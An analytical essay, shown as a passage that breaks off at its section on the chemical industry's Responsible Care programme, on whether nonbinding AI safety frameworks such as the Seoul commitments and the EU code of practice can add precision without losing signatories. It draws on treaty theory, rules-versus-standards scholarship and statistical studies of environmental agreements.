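# Whether Nonbinding AI Safety Frameworks Can Become More Precise Without Losing Adoption

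## What it means for a voluntary framework to become more precise

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and, in extreme cases, hold back a model whose risks they cannot control. Most of these promises were not required by law. A nonbinding framework is a text that states such commitments without itself creating a legal duty. Most of these frameworks began in general terms, which many parties can accept. Governments, researchers and some of the companies have since tried to make them more precise by adding thresholds, dates, named tests and outside checkers. It is an open question whether they can do this without driving signatories away, or keeping signatories who don't do what they promised. The question is difficult partly because people use "more precise" to describe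 several different changes.

### The main texts

Some of these texts are joint commitments by companies, governments or both. In July 2023 leading US developers accepted the eight pledges in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), including one on red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find out what harm it can do. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven actions, from risk assessment to data protection, that any organisation building advanced AI can choose to endorse. In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* announced that each would publish a safety framework.

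A company safety framework, the kind of document that the Seoul signatories promised, is one developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. The first appeared in September 2023, and there were twelve by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of frontier models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the closest to law because companies that voluntarily sign it can use it to comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them whether they sign or not. The code went through three drafts before the final text of July 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

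### Obligation, precision and delegation

The usual vocabulary for comparing such texts comes from the study of treaties. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes how law-like an international agreement is along three dimensions. Obligation is the degree to which a commitment binds those who accept it. Precision is the degree to which the rules unambiguously define the conduct they require, permit or forbid. Delegation is the degree to which the parties have authorized third parties to interpret, apply or add to the rules, or to settle disputes over them.

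Legal obligation, precision and the authority given to third parties are all matters of degree, and each can vary without the others. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, yet it gives almost no authority to any third party. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an accord on security and cooperation in Europe, is moderately precise, but its parties deliberately kept it from being legally binding. Agenda 21, the programme that states adopted at the 1992 Rio conference on environment and development, has highly detailed norms on many issues and no legal force. These examples show that a text can be precise without being law, but they leave open whether the parties to a loose text will accept a tighter one later.

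Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, two of the five authors, also use a shorthand that lists obligation, precision and delegation in that order. A capital letter marks a high level, a small letter a moderate level and a dash a low level. Fully developed law is {O, P, D}, and the Helsinki Final Act, as described above, is {–, p, –}. A dash means "low", not "absent", because a consultative body that only helps the parties bargain still counts as a little delegation. An institution that gathers information and monitors the parties is marked with a small d, and a strong court with a capital D. A loosely worded voluntary AI text would start at {–, –, –}. Adding definite tests and dates moves it towards {–, P, –}, and an outside auditor with real access might bring it to {–, P, d}.

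In the scheme's strict sense, obligation means a legal bond, and every voluntary AI text scores low on it. These texts still differ in ways worth recording, so it helps to read the term more widely, as a range from aspiration to duty. Companies that signed in Seoul accepted sentences built on "will". The Hiroshima code mostly uses "should", and it calls for "appropriate measures" and for attention to particular risks "as appropriate". Such discretionary language leaves the decision to the company, and it can appear alongside a number. In the passage that METR quotes, xAI's framework outlines "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures that xAI may utilize". Even if the thresholds are exact, "may" leaves xAI free not to use them.

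Abbott and colleagues explain precision using a distinction from domestic law. A rule ("do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour") settles in advance which conduct is unacceptable, while a standard ("do not drive recklessly") leaves that to be decided afterwards, on the facts of the case. Standards work tolerably well where courts exist to apply them. American antitrust law, for example, has relied on a few very general phrases for more than a century because judges have worked out what they mean. There is usually no such court between states, so the parties whose conduct is at issue end up interpreting the vague norm themselves.

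AI companies are in much the same position. A company that promises "appropriate" testing is the first, and often the only, judge of what counts as appropriate. A framework can remove some of that discretion by specifying more in the text beforehand, or by keeping the text general and letting an outsider interpret it. A milder option is interpretive guidance, a document that explains what existing commitments require without changing their wording.

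*The Concept of Legalization* places provisions on a scale of precision, from those that raise only narrow questions of interpretation to those so general that nobody can determine whether conduct complies. The paper concedes that finer measurement is difficult. Two versions of the same promise are usually easy to rank, but ranking different frameworks, such as Amazon's and the Hiroshima code, would require considerable judgement.

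### Precision and strictness

Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave strictness, or how much a text demands, out of the three dimensions. They treat a rule's content and strictness as separate from its legal form.

A promise to run one named test a year is much more precise than a promise to "test models before release", because anyone with the dated test report can see whether the company kept it. It may also demand far less. The vaguer promise covers every model a company releases, while a company that releases six models in a year could keep the more precise one by running the named test on one model and releasing the other five untested.

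A vague rule can restrict behaviour more than a precise one. If drivers normally do 50 miles per hour and take "drive slowly" to mean 10 miles per hour below that, a "drive slowly" sign will slow traffic more than a speed limit of 55. Abbott and colleagues, who credit this example to the legal philosopher Fred Schauer, add that drafters can also use precise language to create exceptions and loopholes. But they regard both cases as departures from the usual pattern. Where no third party has authority to interpret a rule, general wording mostly lets people read it in their own favour, which weakens its effect on behaviour. The same seems true of AI, where a vague promise is strict only if the company chooses to read it that way.

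Without this distinction, it is easy to misread why companies leave or stay. Suppose a revised commitment contains a deadline, a paid outside audit and a lower limit on acceptable risk, and two companies then withdraw. They may have had no objection to the clearer wording but not wanted to pay for the audit or delay a release, so their withdrawal would not show that precision drove them out. If the drafters instead replace a demanding but vague sentence with an exact but trivial one, every signatory will probably stay, but this would be weak evidence that precision is harmless.

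In practice, making a commitment more precise can also make it stricter for some signatories. A company that has privately taken "test before release" to mean an afternoon of trials by its own staff will have to do more under any serious definition of "test", even if the drafters only meant to write down what the other signatories were already doing. Judging whether a revision makes the framework stricter therefore requires knowing what each signatory was doing before the change, as well as comparing the old and new texts.

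### One promise in three wordings

An invented example shows how the dimensions move. A company wants to promise that it will test for dangerous capabilities, and it could write any of these:

- *As a principle:* "We will test our models for dangerous capabilities."
- *As a commitment with a threshold:* "Before we release a model, we will test whether it can give a novice substantial help in making a known biological weapon. If it can, we will not release it without further safeguards."
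- *As a measurable rule:* "From 1 March, an outside laboratory named in the annex will run the annexed test on every new model at least thirty days before release. If the model scores above 60 per cent, we will not release it until the laboratory has confirmed in writing that the safeguards in the annex are in place."

A company could satisfy the principle with almost any activity that could reasonably be called testing. The commitment with a threshold is more precise. It relies on a capability threshold, a stated level of model ability at which a framework calls for further safeguards. It specifies the danger, the timing and the consequence, but the company still decides what counts as "substantial help". The measurable rule leaves little room for interpretation and gives an outsider part of the decision, so it increases delegation as well as precision.

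A more precise rule is not necessarily stricter. If the company raises the threshold from 60 to 99 per cent, the rule is just as precise, but it might be years before it delays a release. If the test is badly chosen, the rule might not delay releases at any threshold.

The real texts fall between these wordings. The White House pledge on red-teaming is somewhat more precise than a bare principle. It applies to major public releases of models beyond the 2023 frontier and names areas for attention, including biological risk, cyber capabilities and self-replication. However, it does not specify any red-teaming result that would require a company to stop. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that the commitments also do not specify who will audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

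In Seoul the companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) includes the condition that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached. But each company picks its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", so the companies have in effect promised to write more precise commitments later.

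Companies did that later writing in their own frameworks, with uneven precision. In the extracts that METR collected, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biological and chemical risk when it gives novices "meaningful" help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. This definition gives an exact baseline year but leaves "meaningful" open to interpretation. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds by arguing that they allow flexibility while the science is young. The EU code asks signatories for "measurable" risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, but it also leaves each company to define the tiers.

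### Signing, practising and staying

Adoption includes three things: signing a text, putting it into practice, and staying with it when the wording changes. These need separate counts because signing is easy and public, while putting the text into practice takes more effort and is often hard to see from outside the company.

Suppose ten companies pledge to publish test results before every release. All ten do so in the first year, but by the third year six have quietly stopped. None has withdrawn, since a company that stops complying with a voluntary framework rarely has a reason to announce it, so a study that measured adoption by signatures would show no change. The gap between signing and complying can also exist from the start. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six organisations that accepted the Seoul commitments and had not published the framework they promised.

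Staying in a framework means something slightly different when a company has written it to restrain itself. There is no group to leave, and the company can rewrite a threshold it finds inconvenient and then comply fully with the new version. Loosening the framework is therefore the closest equivalent to withdrawing from it.

A company can also adopt a framework selectively, remaining a signatory while declining some of its commitments. The EU code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and xAI chose to sign only the last, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The European Commission lists xAI separately from the full signatories and expects it to show by other means that it meets the AI Act's duties on transparency and copyright. A simple count of signatories would miss this distinction. When drafters tighten one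 chapter, partial signature may be the first sign that adoption is weakening, well before any company leaves.

Learning from a case in which a voluntary text was tightened therefore requires a record of four things. One example is the four-point White House plan that six developers signed in September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarised the plan as independent audits and "robust internal controls".

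1. **What changed in the wording.** At a meeting in December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the January date. That adds dates, but no test and no threshold.
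2. **Whether the demand also became stricter.** Probably only a little. Audits and controls were in the plan from the beginning, and the main addition is that the companies can no longer put them off indefinitely.
3. **What happened to adoption, in each of its forms.** Six companies attended the December meeting, with SpaceX named where the September list had xAI. This is evidence that they had stayed for two months. Evidence of practice could come only once the deadlines had passed.
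4. **What pressure stood behind the text.** Here it was an administration that had called the companies in and published their deadlines. With the EU code it is a statute, since a company that does not sign must, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, demonstrate compliance with the AI Act in some other way. A company that stays under that kind of pressure might well have left a text that had none behind it.

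## What theory predicts about precision and participation

Political scientists developed most of the relevant theory to explain treaties between states. Economists and lawyers added work on industry programmes and on regulation. Some of this theory suggests that a text will lose members as it becomes more demanding, and some describes ways to tighten a text without losing them. The research on treaties is mostly about how much a text demands or whether it binds, and seldom about precision alone, so its conclusions apply to precision only under certain conditions.

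### Agreements that demand little

By the mid-1990s, a group of scholars had concluded that states generally kept treaties without much threat of punishment. When a state fell short, they thought, the cause was usually ambiguous wording, limited capacity, or social or economic change outside its control. If they were right, clearer wording should improve compliance. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that compliance was high but doubted that this made enforcement unimportant.

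They tell a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to rehearsal time have harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts at home and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, hears about equally few mistakes in both, and concludes that rehearsals make no difference. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. Similarly, states rarely put great effort into negotiating a treaty they expect to break, so a high rate of compliance may only mean that they chose easy treaties.

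Downs and colleagues call the missing variable depth, meaning how far an agreement makes the parties depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what they would have done, so the paper proposes estimating it roughly from their position at signing or the trend before it. By that measure, several well-known agreements look shallow. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze land-based missile launchers at about their existing number and left both superpowers free to improve their weapons. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting emissions came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required them.

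Depth is similar to strictness, but measuring it means comparing the text with what the parties would probably have done anyway. An AI company that writes its current testing routine into a policy in great detail will have an excellent compliance record without having changed its behaviour.

To show why deep agreements are harder to keep, Downs and colleagues model two states that agree to cut tariffs from a starting level of 100 per cent. Both gain if both cut, but each gains more, for a time, by cheating while the other complies. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the agreement, so deterring it takes a longer punishment. In their example, a threat to suspend cooperation for two periods is enough to support a cut of 5 per cent, but even a threat to suspend it forever cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent. These figures depend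 on the payoffs they assumed. The general pattern, that deeper commitments need stronger punishment, matters for voluntary texts because most of them have no punishment beyond bad publicity.

This argument doesn't imply that precision is harmful in itself, but the paper's cases suggest that exact wording doesn't guarantee compliance. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s let its parties convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* both came closer to 36,000. The treaty also left "naval base" and "fortification" undefined, which made it harder to say how far Japan had broken its promise not to fortify its island territories.

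Oil tankers are a more hopeful case. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited how much oil they could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the limit. States then agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance was almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space. Both requirements were fairly precise, but the second worked better because inspectors in port could check for the equipment and port authorities could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. For an AI framework, this favours commitments that outsiders can check, such as a signed report from a named laboratory, over numerical thresholds that only the developer can measure.

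Downs and colleagues are more tentative about membership than about the rest of their argument. They suggest that a group could admit only states that will seldom need to break the rules, and could then set and enforce deeper ones. This might explain why many deep regimes are small and why large ones tend to be shallow. But they say they do not know whether states must choose between an ambitious agreement and a broad one, so the trade-off is a conjecture about depth. If it holds, a revision that only writes down what every signatory already does should lose no members, because it has no depth. Some resistance should be expected when a revision adds depth by taking away a signatory's freedom to read a vague promise in its own favour.

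### Starting with a soft text

Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, explain why parties might sensibly begin with a loose agreement even if they eventually want a tight one. They define soft law as an arrangement weaker in obligation, precision or delegation than fully developed law. Such an arrangement is easier to reach, intrudes less on sovereignty, and helps parties with different interests compromise. Parties unsure how burdensome a rule will be can also try a general version first and commit to details once they have some experience.

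The learning may consist of new information, for instance about which tests predict real danger, or of changes in the parties' preferences as they work together. Either could lead a signatory to accept a threshold in the third year that it would have refused in the first. On this account, early vagueness is not a sign of bad faith.

The account is weaker on why parties would take the second step. A company that has learned exactly how much a safeguard costs may be less willing to promise it than before. A signatory may also be content with the general text, since it already gets credit for signing. Abbott and Snidal mention that parties could avoid some of this by writing a precise agreement from the beginning and including provisions for renegotiating it. This schedules the review in advance, but parties must accept an exact obligation while they are still unsure of its effects.

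Other arguments concern whether a text binds. In *International Soft Law*, Guzman and Meyer (2010) define soft law by its lack of binding force and explicitly decline to define it by vagueness. They give four reasons why states might choose it, with different implications for precision.

The simplest case is coordination, where everyone benefits from following the same rule and nobody gains by departing from it, so the parties only need to agree on one. A common format for reporting AI incidents might be an example. Precision should drive away few members in such cases, because a vague format would defeat the purpose.

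Guzman and Meyer call their second explanation loss avoidance. A state that breaks a binding agreement damages its reputation and may face retaliation, but the other side does not gain as much as the violator loses. Binding law deters more violations, but those that still happen destroy more value, so parties that expect some breaches may prefer a nonbinding text. This suggests that a company could accept an exact threshold in a voluntary policy that it would refuse in a contract, because missing it would do less damage. The weaker obligation also makes the company's commitment weaker evidence that it will comply.

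In Guzman and Meyer's third explanation, states that are unsure whether a rule will suit future circumstances may want a leading state to be able to depart from it and bring the others along, which is quicker than formal renegotiation. The same freedom allows a state to break the rule for its own advantage while its partners still bear the burden of complying. Guzman and Meyer expect parties to choose soft law when the benefit of useful departures exceeds the harm from selfish ones. With AI, the two would often be hard to tell apart. If a leading developer drops a threshold and calls it outdated, it may be correcting a bad rule or evading a good one, and its rivals have a reason to follow in either case.

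The last explanation in the paper is "international common law". When a tribunal or international organisation interprets a binding rule, it shapes what everyone expects the rule to require, including states that would never have agreed to that reading in a negotiation. The rule becomes more precise without a new round of signatures. However, this requires a binding rule and an institution with authority to interpret it, and most voluntary AI texts have neither.

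### Starting with a few willing members

Drafters can also begin with fewer members. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) observe that multilateral organisations usually grow over time, and explain why founders might admit new members in sequence according to those members' preferences. They call this strategy sequential construction.

A framework can end up stricter with the same members if those who want strict rules write it before the others join. Suppose eight companies are deciding how demanding a framework should be on a scale from 0 to 10. Three want a 9 and five want a 5. If all eight write it together and decide by majority, they will settle on 5. If the three write it first, they will settle on 9. They can then admit the other five only if they accept the existing text, and require six of eight votes to change it, so the newcomers cannot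 weaken it by themselves.

This strategy works only if the five would rather join at 9 than stay out. States often have strong reasons to join an organisation, such as access to its markets. A voluntary AI code has less to offer, and the founders alone face delays and audits while they wait for the others to join. In a fast commercial race, that might be enough to make the founders give up.

### Membership as a reputation

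Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash developed an answer to that question in their work on voluntary environmental programmes, including *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006). Customers, regulators and neighbours usually cannot see how carefully a factory handles its waste. Membership of a respected programme gives them some evidence, so they may reward members with sales, goodwill or lighter supervision. Economists call such a benefit a club good because the programme can deny it to outsiders and one member can enjoy it without using it up for the others.

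The reputation is valuable only if membership distinguishes careful firms from careless ones. Potoski and Prakash therefore look at how much a programme requires and how it deals with members who shirk. Audits, public disclosure and sanctions make shirking riskier. If a programme has none of these, careless firms can join for the label, and outsiders will eventually stop giving any member credit for it.

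In the argument from depth, a stricter text mainly makes membership more burdensome. Club theory predicts that it also makes membership more valuable, so the number of members could rise or fall. Precision matters here because an auditor needs something definite to check, such as a named test and a date. But a more credible code will bring its members no more business if AI companies' customers do not know or care which developers have signed it. Governments, insurers and prospective employees might care more, but establishing that would require data on actual programmes.

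### An illustration with ten firms

A small model can make the disagreement more exact. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers.

Ten firms, numbered 1 to 10, decide whether to join a programme. The cost to firm *i* is *p* × *i*, where *p* is the precision of the text. Firm 1 already does most of what a precise text would require, while firm 10 would have to change a great deal. Every member receives the same benefit, *B*. A firm joins if *B* is at least as large as its cost, so firm *i* joins if *i* ≤ *B*/*p*.

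| Benefit of membership | *p* | *B* | *B*/*p* | Firms that join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Fixed at 4 | 0.8 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Grows with precision, as 10*p*² | 0.4 | 1.6 | 4 | 4 |
| Grows with precision, as 10*p*² | 0.8 | 6.4 | 8 | 8 |

If the benefit *B* is fixed, doubling the precision *p* halves the membership. If the benefit grows with the square of precision, doubling the precision doubles the membership. Adoption therefore falls only if *B*/*p* falls, and in club theory a more precise text keeps all its members only if the benefit grows at least in proportion to precision. For example, if *B* rises from 4 to 6 while *p* doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, three of the ten firms leave even though members gain more than before.

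The vague version of the second programme is also worth so little that only four firms join. Actual AI texts do not fit this pattern, since sixteen companies signed the loosely worded Seoul commitments. Perhaps signing was almost no burden, or perhaps it brought benefits unrelated to the wording, such as good relations with the governments that had invited them. If it brought such benefits, they may stay roughly fixed when the text becomes more precise, and the first two rows of the table would be the better guide.

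The model leaves out several things that could reverse its results, most importantly the burden that vagueness places on firms. A company that promises "appropriate" safeguards cannot know what a government or a journalist will later say the word required. It may spend more than it needs to, or spend too little and be criticised. It may also lose business to a rival that reads the same sentence less strictly. Suppose this uncertainty adds 5 × (1 − *p*) to each firm's cost, an amount that shrinks as precision, *p*, rises. With the benefit fixed at 4, two firms join at a precision of 0.4 and three join at 0.8, so greater precision raises membership even without improving the programme's reputation.

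The model also treats precision as strictness by assuming that more precise text costs more to follow. If drafters make the text clearer without asking for more, the cost need not rise. The model further assumes that members comply. If nobody checks, a firm can sign and ignore the text at almost no cost, so all ten will join at any level of precision. A full list of signatories would then show only that signing cost firms almost nothing.

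### Whether precision makes law effective

In *Alternatives to "Legalization"* (2001), Martha Finnemore and Stephen Toope question the framework behind much of this reasoning, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues' scheme of obligation, precision and delegation. They argue that the scheme describes the formal features of law but misses much of what makes people obey the law. In their view, law is effective when those subject to it regard it as legitimate, and legitimacy grows out of shared practice and a fair process of making rules. Some very influential norms are general, and customary law often has no agreed text.

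They draw on the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who listed clarity, consistency and not asking the impossible among the qualities that lead people to feel bound by a rule. They object only to treating precision as a measure of progress. If lawyers at three companies wrote an exact threshold without consulting the other companies, people could feel no obligation to follow it, while a looser sentence that engineers across the industry accept as good practice might change what they do.

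This is plausible, and it gives drafters a reason to care about who takes part in a revision. It is hard to test, because researchers often infer that a norm is legitimate from the fact that people follow it. It is also less useful to an outsider who wants to know whether an AI company kept its commitments. Engineers inside the company may share a strong sense of what responsible testing means, but an outsider needs a more definite claim to check.

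### Deciding in advance or afterwards

Legal scholars have asked when a precise rule is worth the effort of writing it. In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, Diver (1983) distinguishes three qualities that people tend to conflate when they ask for precision. A rule is transparent if its words have a well-defined meaning for the people it addresses, accessible if they can apply it without much difficulty, and congruent if it produces the results the policymaker wanted.

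His example is a rule on when airline pilots must retire. The aim is for pilots to stop flying when the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training a replacement. One version bars pilots from flying once they turn 60. Another bars anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". A third uses tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements. The age rule is transparent and easy to apply, but it grounds many capable pilots and may leave some dangerous ones flying. The "unreasonable risk" version seems closer to the aim, although people will disagree about what it means. The tables are objective and may distinguish safe pilots from dangerous ones well, but they are laborious to use.

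People drafting AI safety frameworks have much the same choice. A rule that covers every model trained with more than a stated amount of computing power resembles the birthday rule. Anyone who knows how much computing power was used to train a model can apply it, but it may cover harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones. A long set of capability tests is more like the tables.

Diver doubts that drafters can avoid these trade-offs by amending the text. If they add a list of factors to "unreasonable risk", such as age and alertness, they gain little unless they also define the factors and say how much each one counts. The White House pledge on red-teaming, which lists areas for attention, has this weakness. Diver also warns against judging transparency from the words alone. If everyone in aviation understood "unreasonable risk" to mean "older than 60", the vague version would be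 as transparent as the birthday rule. Similarly, a phrase like "meaningful help" in an AI framework could become fairly precise without being reworded if evaluators came to agree on what it meant.

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares the costs of deciding what the law requires before people act, through a rule, and after they act, through a standard. A rule is usually more expensive to write. A standard is usually more expensive to use, because people must predict how a judge will interpret it and the judge must then decide what it requires. People are also more likely to follow a rule if they can learn cheaply what it requires. The choice therefore depends partly on how often the question will come up.

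*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes when a rule's content is set from how detailed it is. The birthday rule and the medical tables both fix their content in advance, but the birthday rule is far simpler. Similarly, the drafters of an AI code can set one crude threshold now, or keep a general sentence and have an evaluator apply a very detailed test to each case later.

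Whether a precise test is worth writing depends partly on how often it is used, as a second hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose that drafting the test takes 120 units of effort and that each use saves 10 units compared with arguing the matter from the beginning. After twelve uses, the savings equal the drafting effort. If one company uses the test once a month, it must stay valid for more than twelve months to be worth writing. If it goes out of date after six months, it has saved only 60 units, and the drafters are 60 units worse off than if they had kept the general wording.

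The result changes if several companies share the test. Ten companies that each use it monthly together save 100 a month and recover the drafting cost in less than six weeks. Wide adoption can therefore make precision worthwhile, which is a reason to write detailed tests jointly even when each company has its own framework. The calculation assumes that people stop using a test once it is out of date. If a company keeps passing an old test and citing the result, as might happen, the test does harm. Whether precision is worthwhile also depends heavily on how long AI thresholds last.

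Waiting has another advantage when drafters do not know what compliance costs. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models a setting in which firms know their own compliance costs but the regulator does not. Under a standard, the firms act first. The regulator infers their costs from what they do and sets a more suitable requirement. Firms that guessed wrong must then pay to adjust. The standard is more attractive when costs are uncertain and adjustment is cheap, which supports starting with general words and tightening them after some experience.

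In the model, firms that are large relative to the market also choose their early behaviour with the later requirement in mind. This danger seems especially relevant to AI, where a few developers make up much of the industry. A developer that expects drafters to turn current practice into the precise rule has a reason to keep its current practice modest. Rules set in advance avoid this problem because nothing a firm does afterwards can change them. Drafters who prefer to begin with a vague text could reduce the problem by getting cost estimates from outside laboratories, so that they don't depend solely on the largest signatories for this information.

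## Statistical studies of treaties and industry programmes

The most direct evidence on whether exact wording discourages membership comes from environmental treaties, and it is mixed. In the largest study, treaties with numerical targets attracted fewer countries, but treaties with monitoring did not. Research on industry programmes is mostly about a different risk, that firms will join an unenforced programme and then do little. None of these researchers could change a text's wording while holding everything else fixed, so their results are only indirect evidence about the effects of precision.

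### Numerical targets and ratification

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, examined 211 global environmental treaties and protocols, all open to every country. They counted how many countries had ratified each one by 2006, adjusting for how long it had been open. They also recorded whether each text had certain features. A treaty counted as specific if it put a number on a standard or goal, as the Kyoto Protocol does with its emission targets. They then used a regression to estimate how much ratification differed between treaties with and without each feature, holding the other recorded features constant.

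| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications | Significant at the 5 per cent level? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | Yes |
| Assistance to all members | +79% | Yes |
| Assistance to developing countries | +648% | Yes |

On these estimates, if a treaty without targets had 100 ratifications, a similar treaty with targets would have about 70. The published standard error gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 51 to 96, so the loss could be as small as about 4 ratifications or as large as about 49.

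Bernauer and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of a general conflict between depth and participation, since neither monitoring nor enforcement seemed to deter anyone from joining. This is a reasonable summary of their table as a whole, but the first row, which is the most relevant to wording, suggests that there is a conflict.

The estimate is also fragile. Bernauer's *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, an earlier version of the study, used 212 treaties and a model with more treaty features, including majority voting. It found a loss from specific targets of only about 13 per cent, which was not statistically significant. The later paper reports that its main results held in models with some further features, but the estimate changes so much between two similar models that it deserves limited confidence.

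The yes-or-no coding also ignores how strict a target is. A treaty with an easy target and one with a severe target both count as specific, as did three quarters of all treaties in the data for the earlier version. The researchers tried finer scales, but these left almost no treaties in many of the categories and made the coding less reliable. The 30 per cent figure therefore mixes precision with strictness, and the data cannot separate the two.

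A similar doubt applies to monitoring, because Bernauer and colleagues cannot rule out that most monitoring and enforcement provisions in these treaties are largely nominal and gave countries no reason to fear them. An AI developer deciding whether to let an outside auditor examine its unreleased models would therefore learn little from the second and third rows.

Assistance has by far the largest estimated effect. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that a treaty with both specific targets and help for developing countries would attract about five times as many ratifications as one with neither (0.70 × 7.48 ≈ 5.2). The Montreal Protocol, which has a fund to help poorer members phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, fits this pattern, with 164 ratifications despite its exact targets. Negotiators probably also offer assistance when they are especially keen to attract many members, so some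 of the effect may come from their effort to recruit. The estimated effect was also stronger among the poorest countries. The largest AI developers do not need money to run a safety test, but a smaller company might accept a precise testing rule more readily if a government laboratory ran the test for it.

### Exact commitments that differ between members

A precise text can set different requirements for different participants. The Kyoto Protocol sets a different emission level for each country with a target, and Castro (2013) notes in *Regime design and cooperation* that many environmental agreements have separate rules for groups of countries in different circumstances. Such differences matter for the trade-off between breadth and depth.

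In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, Gilligan (2004) uses a formal model to argue that the trade-off in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's voting model comes from assuming that all members must adopt the same policy. Under that assumption, admitting reluctant states weakens the rule for every member.

In Gilligan's own model, one state proposes a separate limit for each state it invites, and bargaining continues until all the invited states accept. In his five-state example, State 1 makes the proposal. Without an agreement, four of the states would each emit 1 unit of pollution and the fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6.

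| Treaty | State 1 | States 2, 3 and 4 (each) | State 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five states | 0.514 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.182 |
| State 5 excluded | 0.465 | 0.333 | 2 | 3.465 |

Including state 5, the dirtiest, makes the treaty deeper. State 5 cuts its pollution by only a third, but states 2, 3 and 4 value that cut so much that they accept far tighter limits on their own pollution.

For AI, this suggests that drafters could write an exact threshold or deadline for each company instead of one for all. The Seoul commitments already allow for this by letting each company choose its own thresholds. But the model requires unanimity. If state 5 refuses, nobody gets a treaty in that round, and Gilligan acknowledges that this removes its incentive to stay out and benefit from the others' restraint. In his example, state 5 would be better off outside a treaty among the others. A voluntary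 AI code gives a reluctant company no such reason to join, because the others can go ahead without it. Companies also compete, and one that accepts a strict limit may object to a rival's exact but looser one.

Chacha and Nussipov have since argued, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, that the trade-off is present when several states first make a trade agreement, because larger groups have more varied preferences. They expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements. This is mildly encouraging for drafters who hope to tighten a text later, although a follow-up trade deal is not the same as a revision.

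Most tests do not look at revisions. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade regime, notes that researchers often state the trade-off as a comparison between regimes when they are created, and that the few tests of this version find little support for it. A company deciding whether to join a new code is in a different position from one that has already signed and now faces a stricter text. The signatory would have to explain why it left, so it could decide to stay, or to stay but quietly stop complying.

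### What treaties leave out

Drafters can also keep reluctant members by leaving a provision out. Koremenos (2012), in *What's Left Out and Why?*, studied such omissions in a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Only 77 (33 per cent) contained formal provisions for punishing a member that broke the rules.

Many agreements do not need punishment provisions, so Koremenos first estimated which ones did. Her model predicts whether an agreement has such a provision from the problem its parties faced. Strong incentives to cheat, for example, raised the probability by about 30 percentage points on average, while agreements between two states were less likely to have one. The model classified about 85 per cent of the agreements correctly. It also predicted punishment provisions in fourteen agreements that had none, including the International Covenant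 on Civil and Political Rights. Koremenos treats these as cases where the parties may have deliberately left the provisions out.

If drafters omit punishment to hold a varied group together, the parties to these fourteen agreements should be unusually different from each other. The evidence is mixed. They differed from each other more than parties to other agreements did on two indices of democracy, but not on a third, and the difference in voting at the United Nations was small and not significant. Fourteen cases is a small sample, and some may be model errors.

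Koremenos did not measure how many states joined or how exact the wording was, so her study does not test the trade-off between precision and adoption. It does make it plausible that drafters adjust a text before anyone signs it. It also suggests that a treaty without a formal punishment clause can still be backed by sanctions. The convention against financing terrorism has no such clause, but a UN Security Council resolution in effect enforces it.

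### Responsible Care

Industry programmes are more like AI commitments than treaties are, because their members are companies and no treaty binds them. The most relevant is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association created in 1989. Public opinion of the industry had been falling, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. All of the association's members, about 180 companies, had to adopt the programme.

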